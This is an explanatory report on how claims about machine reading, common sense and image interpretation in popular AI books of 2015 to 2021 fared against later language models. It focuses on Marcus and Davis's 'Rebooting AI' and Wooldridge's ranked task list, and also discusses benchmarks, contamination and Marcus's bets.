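# How capability claims in popular AI books of 2015–2021 fared against large language models

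## The books, the language models that followed, and how to grade a claim

In the second half of the 2010s, artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of popular non-fiction. Deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers on large collections of examples, had rapidly improved image and speech recognition. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players, by four games to one. Many books of 2015–2021 explained such systems to general readers, and several also made claims about what machines could not do with language, reasoning and common sense. Common sense here means the everyday knowledge of people, objects and events that readers use to fill in what a text leaves unsaid. Those claims can now be tested against the large language models that followed, which are neural networks that learn to predict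 text.

This report examines seven books. *The Book of Why*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie, and *Artifictional Intelligence*, by the sociologist Harry Collins, came out in 2018. Three more followed in 2019: *Rebooting AI*, by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis; *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, by Melanie Mitchell; and *Human Compatible*, by Stuart Russell. Michael Wooldridge's *The Road to Conscious Machines* appeared in 2020 and Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The seven were chosen because each contains a testable claim about language, reasoning or common sense and a view on AI's dangers, so they are not a random sample. Testable claims are easier to prove wrong than vague ones, and the share of failures among these books is weak evidence about popular AI books in general.

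The second condition matters because writers who doubted AI's capabilities often also doubted that it would cause a catastrophe. A reviewer in Communications of the ACM compared Mitchell's book with Toby Walsh's *Android Dreams* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. In the reviewer's account, Mitchell and Walsh thought superintelligence (machines more intelligent than people) was at least several decades away, and worried about faulty and biased machines that people trust too much. Tegmark seemed to expect superintelligence soon and opened with a story of a computer taking over the world. Russell's book is a useful comparison because it does not fit this pattern.

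### The machines the authors knew

Siri, the voice assistant that Apple put on the iPhone in 2011, matched spoken requests to a limited set of services. Google Translate translated text between languages, using neural networks from 2016. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by searching stored text for candidate answers and scoring them. Image captioners learned from photographs with human-written descriptions and produced a sentence about a new picture. Each of these systems did one job, and a critic could usually expose its limits by asking for something slightly different.

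A large language model has no such fixed job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writing team included more than 100 independent experts, describes the development of these models in roughly the following stages.

1. Developers gather text from across the internet and filter out duplicates and harmful material.
2. In pre-training, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next "token", a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. In mathematical terms, training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the actual next word. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more.
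3. The resulting base model only continues text. To make it answer questions, people write sample conversations and developers train the model further on those.
4. People rank several replies to the same message. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings, and further training shifts the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly.
5. For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer. The model writes out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely.

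No one writes a grammar, a list of facts about the world or a set of inference rules into the model at any stage. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that predicting words might teach a model other skills because varied text contains natural demonstrations of many tasks. For instance, a web page that gives a French sentence and then its English version demonstrates translation. Several of the seven book authors doubted that this kind of learning could go far enough.

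### From GPT-2 to December 2026

That 2019 announcement introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that was pre-trained on 8 million web pages and given no further training. It could write a coherent page on familiar subjects about half the time. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. GPT-3 followed in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) showed that the model could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. GPT-3's developers also trained a series of smaller models and found that performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. Five of the seven books came out before 2020, and all seven came out before ChatGPT.

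OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and its co-founder Sam Altman called it an "early demo of what's possible" (The Decoder, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*). OpenAI had trained a model from the GPT-3.5 series on the sample conversations and human rankings described above. At the launch, the company warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense (OpenAI, 2022). The next change came on 12 September 2024 with o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) to use a chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and scored above people with doctorates on a test of physics, biology and chemistry. By July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical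 Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

As of December 2026, the leading models converse fluently in many languages, answer graduate-level science questions as well as specialists do, and carry out long software jobs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the software work by time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete. In METR's original plot, the time horizon of leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November update added much longer tasks, and some abilities still grew exponentially. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Models do less well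 at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, as Newsroom America reported, and the models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead Epoch's own capability index, on tasks from the group's daily work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

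To measure a model's time horizon, METR first times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. A horizon of eight hours therefore refers to work that takes a skilled professional eight hours, however long the model runs. Results can still be uneven on shorter tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied on the rest.

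The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they show little about whether a model can follow a story. They are relevant to the seven books mainly for the question of how soon machines might become dangerous.

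### Five kinds of claim

"Computers cannot do this" can mean several things, and the same evidence may refute one meaning but not another. The invented examples below all concern the ability to explain a joke.

| Kind of claim | Invented example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Status: what systems could do when the book came out | "No program today can explain a joke." | A program of that date that could |
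| Timing: how soon or how late an ability will arrive | "No program will explain jokes before 2050." | Success before 2050 |
| Method: a given technique will not produce the ability | "Deep learning will never yield a program that explains jokes." | A deep-learning program that does |
| Requirement: the ability needs some ingredient | "Only a program with a body could explain jokes." | Success without a body |
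| Impossibility: no computer, or none of a stated kind, can have the ability | "No computer will ever explain a joke." | Success by any computer of that kind |

If a language model without a body explained new jokes well in 2026, that would disprove the timing, method, requirement and impossibility claims, but not the status claim, which describes AI at the time of printing. Method claims need the closest reading because developers now often connect a model to other software, so that it can search the web or run a program it has written. If an author said that deep learning *alone* would not suffice, a success that depends on such tools may not count against the claim.

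Status claims pose a different problem because they can be accurate and still give readers a false picture. Winograd schemas are pairs of nearly identical sentences in which changing a word or phrase changes what a pronoun refers to. GPT-2 got 70.7% of them right, compared with 92% or more for people. An author writing in early 2019 could truthfully have reported that the model fell well short of human readers. But the previous record was 63.7%, and OpenAI expected scores on language tasks to rise with more data and computing power. A present-tense claim leaves out this upward trend, and it stays in print while the systems change.

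Walsh's *Android Dreams* shows how fast this can happen. Walsh supposed that getting AlphaGo to play even chess well would take considerable human effort. The reviewer in Communications of the ACM noted that only a year later, DeepMind's AlphaZero applied the same principles to chess, practised against itself for four hours, and beat the leading chess program, Stockfish, by 28 wins to none in 100 games. Walsh's remark is defensible because AlphaZero was a new program, but a reader who took the remark as a limit on the technique was soon wrong. So when an author uses a status claim to support a stronger claim, the two need separate grades.

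### The grades

A claim has *failed* if systems of the kind it ruled out now do what the author said they would not, or if the ability arrived outside the predicted period. It has *partly failed* if it joins several statements that fared differently, or if models show the ability only in some settings or too unreliably for the purpose the author named. It has *held* if the evidence up to December 2026 still agrees with it. That verdict is final for a status claim but provisional for a method, requirement or impossibility claim, because a later system may overturn it. A claim is *not decidable by performance* if its author would accept no behaviour as a refutation.

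The grade applies to the claim as printed. Authors may later refine their views, sometimes reasonably, but a narrower claim made in 2025 does not change the grade of a broader one made in 2019.

### What makes grading hard

A model may do well on a test because the test was in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. GPT-3's developers checked for it as early as 2020, found little effect on most of their tests, and marked or withheld the doubtful scores. But searching for exact copies misses training items that pose the same task in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched about 260 gigabytes of the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least one such item for every problem in one set of programming exercises. None of the standard filters they tried removed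 more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

The same team then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning over short narratives. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. It did not rise on a related test built from detective stories, but Olmo 3 had scored close to chance on that test before the training, so the comparison is weak. When the researchers diluted the reworded items to the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 in 10,000, the gain on unseen items was still 10 to 11 points. The models were small, and the size of the effect varied between tests.

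Examples from well-known books are especially prone to contamination, because once readers discuss a puzzle online, the puzzle and its answer can enter the next model's training data. A current model's success on the printed wording therefore proves little. A new variant is better evidence, and a differently built test of the same ability is better still. Contamination matters most when the claim was about a general ability. If an author said only that no machine would perform a certain task, a machine that learned the task from close copies still proves the claim wrong.

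Even a clean benchmark, a fixed set of test items for comparing systems with each other and with people, may measure less than its name suggests. Ananya, in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, gives a Winograd schema in which a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" removed or, in the other version, repaired. The system must decide whether "it" is the tree or the roof. The intended solution draws on knowledge of storms and houses, but a model could also succeed because texts mention repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested for such shortcuts in 2021 by altering the sentences until they made no sense. RoBERTa, an earlier language model, still chose the "right" answer at least 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Mitchell concludes more generally that outscoring people on a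 benchmark named after an ability is not the same as surpassing them in that ability.

Failures can mislead in the same way. OpenAI noted at ChatGPT's launch that the model might claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the question was rephrased. A single bad reply is therefore about as weak as evidence as a single good one. Better evidence comes from testing a model on many new questions, worded in different ways, and giving people the same test.

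No number of test items can settle whether good performance shows understanding. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI told Ananya that people must understand something before they can write correctly about it. Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 and other models of that period often could not answer questions about text that a model had generated. That result concerns behaviour, and a later model could answer such questions correctly. The deeper disagreement is about systems that perform well. Some researchers hold that a system which answers well across enough new situations understands in the only sense anyone can test. Others think that understanding depends on how a system produces its answers, or on experience of the things the words refer to, so they can accept every test result without changing their minds.

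Claims about what machines understand often include a prediction that can be tested. If an author writes, "Machines do not understand stories, so they cannot answer questions about them," we can grade the second half whatever understanding turns out to be. But "Machines may answer the questions, but they will not understand the story" makes no testable prediction.

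## Marcus and Davis, Rebooting AI (2019): computers cannot read a children's story

In chapter 4 of *Rebooting AI* (*If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, 2019), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis made one of the bluntest claims in the seven books, that computers cannot read. Marcus is a psychologist who sold a machine-learning company to Uber, and Davis is a computer scientist at New York University. They argued that no machine could reliably understand even a short passage from a children's book. They wanted machines that could, because seven thousand medical papers appear every day, far more than any doctor can read, and they thought a program that could combine the findings would transform medicine.

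### The lost wallet

Their main example comes from *Farmer Boy* by Laura Ingalls Wilder. Nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet full of money in the street, and his father guesses it belongs to a Mr Thompson. Almanzo finds Mr Thompson in a shop and asks whether he has lost a pocketbook, Wilder's word for a wallet. Mr Thompson jumps, slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has, with $1,500 in it. Almanzo asks, "Is this it?" Mr Thompson snatches the wallet, counts the notes twice and says with relief that the boy has not stolen any.

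Marcus and Davis listed five questions that a good reading system should be able to answer. Each answer depends on facts that Wilder left out because her readers already knew them.

| Question | What the reader has to supply |
|---|---|
| Why did Mr Thompson slap his pocket? | People often keep wallets in their pockets, can feel them from the outside, and check at once if they fear they have lost something important. |
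| Did he know the wallet was missing before Almanzo spoke? | People can drop things without noticing. |
| What does Almanzo mean by "Is this it?" | "This" is the wallet in Almanzo's hand and "it" is the one Mr Thompson lost. They turn out to be the same. |
| Who almost lost $1,500? | The money belonged to the wallet's owner, who got it back. |
| Was all of the money still there? | A man who counts his money twice and then relaxes has found all of it. |

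Marcus and Davis explained the slap and "Is this it?" in detail and said that the other questions needed equally rich reasoning. They added that small changes to the story change the answers. If Almanzo had found his own grandmother's wallet, Mr Thompson would have had little reason to panic. If a mugger had taken Mr Thompson's wallet at knifepoint, Mr Thompson would have known it was gone. A list of facts about wallets is not enough, because the reader has to combine the facts differently for each story.

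On 16 November 2018 Marcus and Davis entered the passage into the leading reading model on the Allen Institute for AI's website and asked four easier questions. The model correctly identified how much money was in the pocketbook and who owned it. Its other two answers were wrong: it returned "counted the money" for what was in the pocketbook and "Mr Thompson" for who had found it. Four questions about one passage are a very small test, and Marcus and Davis did not report trying the five harder ones. Still, reading models of that period usually answered by copying a phrase from the text, and no phrase in the passage explains the slap.

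Their second example was a newspaper item from 25 April 2017, which would have been the singer Ella Fitzgerald's 100th birthday. It mentioned that Loren Schoenberg had played saxophone alongside the "First Lady of Song" in 1990, near the end of her career, and had compared her to a vintage bottle of wine. Marcus and Davis asked whether Fitzgerald was alive in 1990, in 1960 and in 1860, whether Schoenberg had ever met her, and whether he thought she was an alcoholic drink. To answer the question about 1860, a reader works out that she was born in 1917 and remembers that nobody is alive before their birth. WolframAlpha, a question-answering service with large built-in databases, could give Fitzgerald's birth and death dates. But when Marcus and Davis asked it whether she was alive in 1960, it treated the question as "Is Ella Fitzgerald alive?" and answered "No".

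The chapter describes many such failures. Google Translate turned a French sentence about eating an avocado for lunch into one about eating a lawyer. *Avocat* can mean either, and people write about lawyers more often. When asked for a nearby fast-food restaurant that was not McDonald's, Siri listed three branches of McDonald's. Google's Talk to Books searched 100,000 books for sentences similar to a question. When Marcus and Davis asked it who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of its 20 answers correctly identified Judas. When they changed "30 pieces of silver" to "30 coins", Judas appeared in 10% of the answers, and when they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none of the answers mentioned him.

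### What the authors claimed

Most of this describes AI in 2018 and 2019. Marcus and Davis wrote that "no AI yet devised could reliably handle queries like these" and that computers were "still functionally illiterate". These descriptions were accurate, and even a year later GPT-3 still made mistakes of the same kind. But their claim that deep learning "can't even begin to tackle" a pronoun puzzle of the Winograd type was too strong even then, because GPT-2 had scored well above chance on such puzzles months before the book came out.

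Marcus and Davis wrote that "robust machine reading is actually still a fairly distant prospect", but gave no date. They were much firmer about the method: "Deep learning is not going to solve this problem." They said the same of end-to-end learning, in which a system learns to turn inputs directly into outputs without separately designed parts for the intermediate steps.

Marcus and Davis gave several reasons why computers could not read the story. Deep learning had no direct way to represent compositionality, the linguists' term for how a sentence's meaning depends on the way its words and phrases fit together. It also had no direct way to store background knowledge and reason with it. A human reader builds a mental model of the characters, what they know and what has happened to them, whereas a translation program matches words and phrases. Marcus and Davis wrote that nobody could ask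 a deep-learning system what would have happened if Mr Thompson had felt a bulge where he expected his wallet, because such a question was "not even part of the paradigm".

They also blamed a shortage of data. Translation programs could learn from the Canadian parliament's records, which are in both English and French. No collection of questions and answers was nearly as large, and even a huge one would cover only a tiny sample of the possible questions. This argument has aged badly because they assumed that a system must learn to answer questions from a database of questions and answers, whereas language models learn mostly from ordinary text.

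Marcus and Davis wrote of machines learning to read, "We don't think this is impossible," and planned to sketch the necessary steps later in the book. They judged classical AI, which relies on symbols and hand-written rules, better than deep learning at putting meanings together but much worse at learning, and said that both approaches lacked common sense. For the restaurant request, they recommended using ordinary computing operations to list nearby fast-food restaurants and then remove every McDonald's.

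### Grape juice and GPT-3

In August 2020 Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 with short, unfinished stories. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. In one story, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested removing the door and sawing it in half. In a third, a lawyer has stained trousers, and in GPT-3's continuation the lawyer wears a bathing suit to court. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) concluded that the model learned correlations between words "and nothing more". They acknowledged that the hundredfold increase in data over GPT-2 had helped, "but only a bit".

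*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) gives the complete results of 157 tests, which were 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis rightly called these numbers "essentially meaningless", because they had first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3, and discarded those it answered sensibly without recording them. The results show that failures were easy to find, but not how often GPT-3 would fail on ordinary questions.

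The article also made GPT-3 look worse than the full results did. Summers-Stay ran most prompts at two settings, one more random than the other. For the table, GPT-3 suggested sawing the door at one setting and taking the table apart at the other, and the authors marked the second answer as a success. GPT-3 also succeeded at one setting and failed at the other on a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. The article printed only the failure each time. *Setting your own homework* (Lampinen, 2026) uses its title phrase for experiments that implicitly favour a researcher's preferred theory, and takes symbolic accounts of the mind as a case study. The description fits these tests fairly well, although Marcus and Davis published everything a reader needs to see the problem.

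Marcus and Davis's best argument was about reliability. GPT-3 answered the grape juice question correctly when they rewrote the story as a multiple-choice question about safe and dangerous mixtures. But a user who does not already know the answer cannot tell which wording will produce the correct one.

In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) repeated 80 of the examples on a newer version of GPT-3. Successes rose from 45% to 50%, and failures fell from 45% to 40%. The marking was strict. In one story, a restaurant forgets to bring a spoon for the soup. GPT-3 sensibly suggested asking the waiter for one, but Davis and Marcus marked the answer as a failure because it added that the diner might ask for a fork or a straw if there were no spoons. They acknowledged that the new version gave far fewer bizarre answers. It also did worse in places. In 2020, GPT-3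 correctly worked out that six frogs minus two plus three makes seven, but in 2022 it said five.

The blogger Scott Alexander had just retested six of the failures from the 2020 article and got four correct answers, one questionable and one wrong. Davis and Marcus objected that retesting failures can reveal only improvement. That is a fair objection to using Alexander's results to measure progress, but it matters less for the claim about the method, because anyone who says a technique will not solve a problem has to explain any success.

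### GPT-4 and after

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years after the book. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that it correctly answered every question in Alexander's post. One question used a children's story from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis, in which Janet wants to buy Jack a top, but Penny tells her not to because he already has one. In 2020 GPT-3 had lost track of Penny's advice, and Marcus and Davis had written that the example was still beyond AI nearly 50 years after the thesis. The story is a good test of their book's claims about reading, because the reader has to follow the word "don't" and realise, without being told, that Jack would make Janet take a second top back.

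GPT-4 may have seen the questions during training, however. A commenter on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* noted that the blog posts by Alexander and Marcus contained GPT-3's continuations, not better ones, so copying them would not obviously help. But Marcus and Davis's article printed correct solutions beside several of the failures, including the ending that Charniak's story calls for. In *My Bet*, Alexander had taken a better precaution with an earlier set of Marcus's prompts that GPT-2 had failed. He paired each with a similar new example and found no sign that OpenAI had added the originals by hand.

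Some critics suspected human intervention rather than contamination. In March 2022 Gary Smith, another sceptic, found that GPT-3 now gave sensible answers to the table and cigarette stories. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) recounts his suspicion that about 40 contractors were writing the answers. OpenAI said it did not hire people to edit generated answers, and Smith accepted that his theory was mistaken. The contractors had instead produced examples for further training.

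The evidence on negation and on combining many documents is less direct. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes models that complete very large software engineering jobs when a computer can easily check the result. To do such a job, a model has to keep many parts of a program consistent, and if it ignores a "not" in the instructions, the program will probably fail its checks. But code is more regular than prose, and a model that can follow a specification may still miss what a novelist implies. Models connected to web search now write answers that draw on many pages, which Talk to Books could not do.

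The timing claim has failed for short, everyday passages like Almanzo's. "Fairly distant" is vague, but Marcus and Davis also called the idea of asking Alexa to compare two newspapers' coverage of the president "just fantasy." Few readers in 2019 would have concluded that such help was only a few years away.

*Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a 2025 post by Benjamin Todd, says that Marcus listed problems that defeated GPT-2 and that GPT-3 solved most of them two years later. GPT-4 then solved most of a new list that had defeated GPT-3. Todd added that Marcus's latest examples came from the free version of ChatGPT and that better models had already overcome those limitations. In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus had accepted Alexander's point that the systems were improving, but he thought the real question was what it means that he and Davis could keep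 breaking them.

Marcus still emphasises reliability, and in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) he points to studies in which companies saw no return on their spending on AI. But returns also depend on prices and on how a company organises its work, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can follow a story. Reliability is a stronger objection for contracts or medical records, which Marcus and Davis also wanted machines to read, because missing one sentence in them can have serious consequences.

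### Marcus's bets

Marcus later made predictions with dates. In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as flexible and resourceful as people, by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and listed five things AI would not be able to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI managed three of them, and Marcus later specified that a single system had to do all three. Others added money until the stake reached $500,000, but Musk had not replied a week later.

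On 30 December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to bet against Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* lists the ten tasks they agreed on, four adapted from the 2022 list. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges will decide what is feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, so a task can count even if nobody has built a system for it.

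The table gives the position in late 2026, more than a year before the bet ends.

| Task | List | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its characters, motives and plot twists | Both | Undecided. Success with written stories does not show that a model can follow pictures and sound. |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | Both | Probably met. The remaining doubt is whether models are reliable over a whole book. |
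| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Both | Partly met. Models can complete projects of this size, but not reliably without bugs. |
| Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Both | Probably met. In 2026 AI developers published research-level proofs with machine-checked versions. The bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20. |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | 2022 | Not shown. This needs a capable robot as well as a model. |
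| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without obvious inventions | 2024 | Undecided. Fluency is no longer the difficulty, but accuracy may be. |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | 2024 | Undecided. Success at one well-known game would not be enough. |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | 2024 | Undecided. A search can confirm that a case exists, but a single invented one fails the task. |
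| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | 2024 | Not shown. |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | 2024 | Not shown. |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | 2024 | Disputable. AI solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, but the judges would have to decide whether those count as scientific discoveries and how much people helped. |

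On code, Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 models would have even odds of completing easily checked jobs that take a person years. It expected 90% reliability only on such jobs that take roughly hours or days. On games, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave AI about an 80% chance of playing Pokémon, or something equally hard, as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. Marcus and Brundage's task is more demanding because the system must cope with almost any new game.

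The number of tasks required matters as much as the tasks themselves. Brundage needs eight of the ten tasks to win the bet, so if the judges reject the books and the screenplays, he has to win all the others. The 2022 challenge requires only three tasks out of five. In an early forecast on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of beating Brundage, but a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030. They gave the novel-reading task a 99% chance. Marcus could therefore win the bet even though AI can do the reading task closest to the one in *Rebooting AI*.

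Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. The table is consistent with that forecast, since even a year later only two tasks have probably been met.

### Do tools rescue the claim about deep learning?

Marcus now argues that recent progress supports the book's case for combining deep learning with other methods. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is better because it is "neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules like those in ordinary programs. On this view, when a model runs code, symbolic AI does an important part of the work. Marcus also counts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProof, which proves theorems, as neurosymbolic.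 *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) likewise rejects the idea that larger models are all the field needs.

Marcus has a point about software and mathematics, where compilers and proof checkers follow exact rules and catch errors that a language model misses. Some current systems also handle the restaurant request as the book recommended, by searching a list and removing every McDonald's. In 2018 Marcus called deep learning "one tool among many", which has held up well as advice on how to build useful systems.

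The claim about reading is different, because a model has to understand from an English sentence that the user wants McDonald's left out before it can write a search that excludes it. The search program only carries out the instruction, while the neural network does the understanding that Marcus and Davis said deep learning could not do.

GPT-4's answers in 2023 are even harder to attribute to tools, because the questions required neither web searches nor programs. The author had asked for answers of 50 words or fewer, which left little room for written-out reasoning. Training on human feedback does not support the method claim either, because it adjusts the same neural network. The method claim was therefore wrong for short passages, even if hybrid systems turn out to be the best way to write software. Size alone may not explain the result, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in training as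 well as scale.

A fair test of Marcus's broader view would give the same model new stories, programming jobs and proofs, with and without tools. If the model could answer questions about the stories only with tools, Marcus would be right about reading too. Without such a test, "neurosymbolic" could describe almost any model that can run a program, and the term would predict very little. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus welcomes a hybrid system that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rival, but notes that its designers built it for one purpose and that the neurosymbolic approach "is not a panacea".

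### The danger the authors saw

Marcus and Davis worried less about a superintelligence seizing control than about people relying on machines that do not understand the world. As in the chapter on reading, they argued that a system without common sense may do well in familiar situations and then fail badly in a new one. They thought this lack was arguably even more pressing for robots than for language programs. The remedy they wanted is in the book's subtitle, *Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*. Marcus's concerns have since widened. A note to the 2024 bet records a worry about rapid progress without major progress on aligning AI with human values. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Marcus now expects AI to cause deaths and considers the industry's self-regulation insufficient.

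## Wooldridge, The Road to Conscious Machines (2020): a ranked list of unsolved tasks

Marcus and Davis asked whether a machine could follow a children's story. Michael Wooldridge, head of the computer science department at the University of Oxford, included this ability in a list of tasks ranked from easy to hard, so his book also implies which tasks machines would learn first. The book came out in Britain in early 2020, shortly before GPT-3, and in the United States in January 2021 as *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*.

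In the introduction, which Macmillan has published online, Wooldridge separated "the grand dream" of AI, a machine with the full range of human abilities, from the daily work of getting computers to do particular tasks that currently require a human brain. The book's Figure 1 puts both on one scale.

### The ranking

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (Bodmer, 2022) says the figure lists tasks in order of difficulty, from arithmetic through complex games and driverless cars to human-level general intelligence. Kirkus Reviews (2020) sorts the book's problems into groups that follow the same order. *Can a machine think?* (Curtis, 2020) mentions two of the hardest tasks: understanding a story well enough to answer questions about it, and interpreting what is really happening in a picture. The descriptions below are the reviewers', so the figure's labels may differ.

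| Position in 2020 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Easy | Arithmetic; sorting |
| Solved after great effort | Playing complex board games such as chess; recognising faces in pictures; answering medical questions; translating words in real time |
| Impressive progress | Driverless cars; automatic captions for pictures |
| Far from solved | Understanding a story and answering questions about it; interpreting what is happening in a picture; producing genuine art; communicating with a person and understanding; human-level general intelligence |

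Translation was already useful to millions of people by 2020, so Wooldridge listed a form of it among the solved problems. He treated translating great literature as a much harder problem.

### The photograph of Matt Smith

In *Why AI Can’t Properly Translate Proust—Yet*, an excerpt from the book, Wooldridge tested two products to show what deep learning lacked. The first was CaptionBot, Microsoft's image captioner. He gave it a family picture of his wife's late grandfather beside Matt Smith, who played the title role in the BBC series *Doctor Who*. Its caption was "I think it's Matt Smith standing posing for a picture", followed by two smiling faces.

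The name was right, but Wooldridge wanted an explanation of the scene. Smith is in costume, so he is probably filming. The rolled-up paper in his pocket is likely to be a script, and the paper cup suggests a tea break. The blue box behind the two men is the TARDIS, the Doctor's time machine, so there must be cameras, lights and a crew close by. CaptionBot could make none of these inferences. It had been trained on enough pictures labelled "Matt Smith" to produce those words when shown his face, but it could not use the name to work out anything else.

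Current models can use the name or the blue box in this way. An image network divides the picture into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers that the language model can process alongside the words of a question. The model learns to connect images and words by training on pictures with text. Most of what it has learned about *Doctor Who*, film sets and tea breaks comes from ordinary writing, so the training data doesn't need to include a captioned photograph of every situation.

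AI Impacts' *Capabilities of SOTA AI* records that GPT-4 could take images as well as text. In one of OpenAI's launch examples, the model explained why a picture of a phone with a bulky old monitor plug in its charging socket was funny. OpenAI chose the example, so it shows only that such an answer was possible.

A more systematic test predates the book. In *From Recognition to Cognition* (2019), Zellers, Bisk and colleagues took scenes from films and asked questions such as why one person is pointing at another. A system had to pick the right answer from four and then the right reason from four. People got both right 85% of the time, and the researchers' system did so 44% of the time. In July 2023, Zhang, Sun and colleagues reported in *GPT4RoI* that a language model connected to an image network had reached 81.6%. They had trained it on the test's practice questions, and choosing between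 prepared answers is easier than explaining a photograph unaided. Even so, the gap between people and the systems tested had shrunk in four years from 41 percentage points to about three.

*The Shallowness of Current AIs*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, reports that models of about 2025 still struggled with clock faces and calendars in problems that most ten-year-olds can handle. Reading a clock depends on the exact angles of two hands, and knowledge of the world does little to help. This is a weakness in image interpretation, but a different one from CaptionBot's.

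No one appears to have published a test of Wooldridge's photograph on a current model. A new test might reverse the original result, because OpenAI trained the first public version of GPT-4 that accepted images to refuse to name people from their faces. A model trained this way could describe the costume and the blue box but decline to name the actor.

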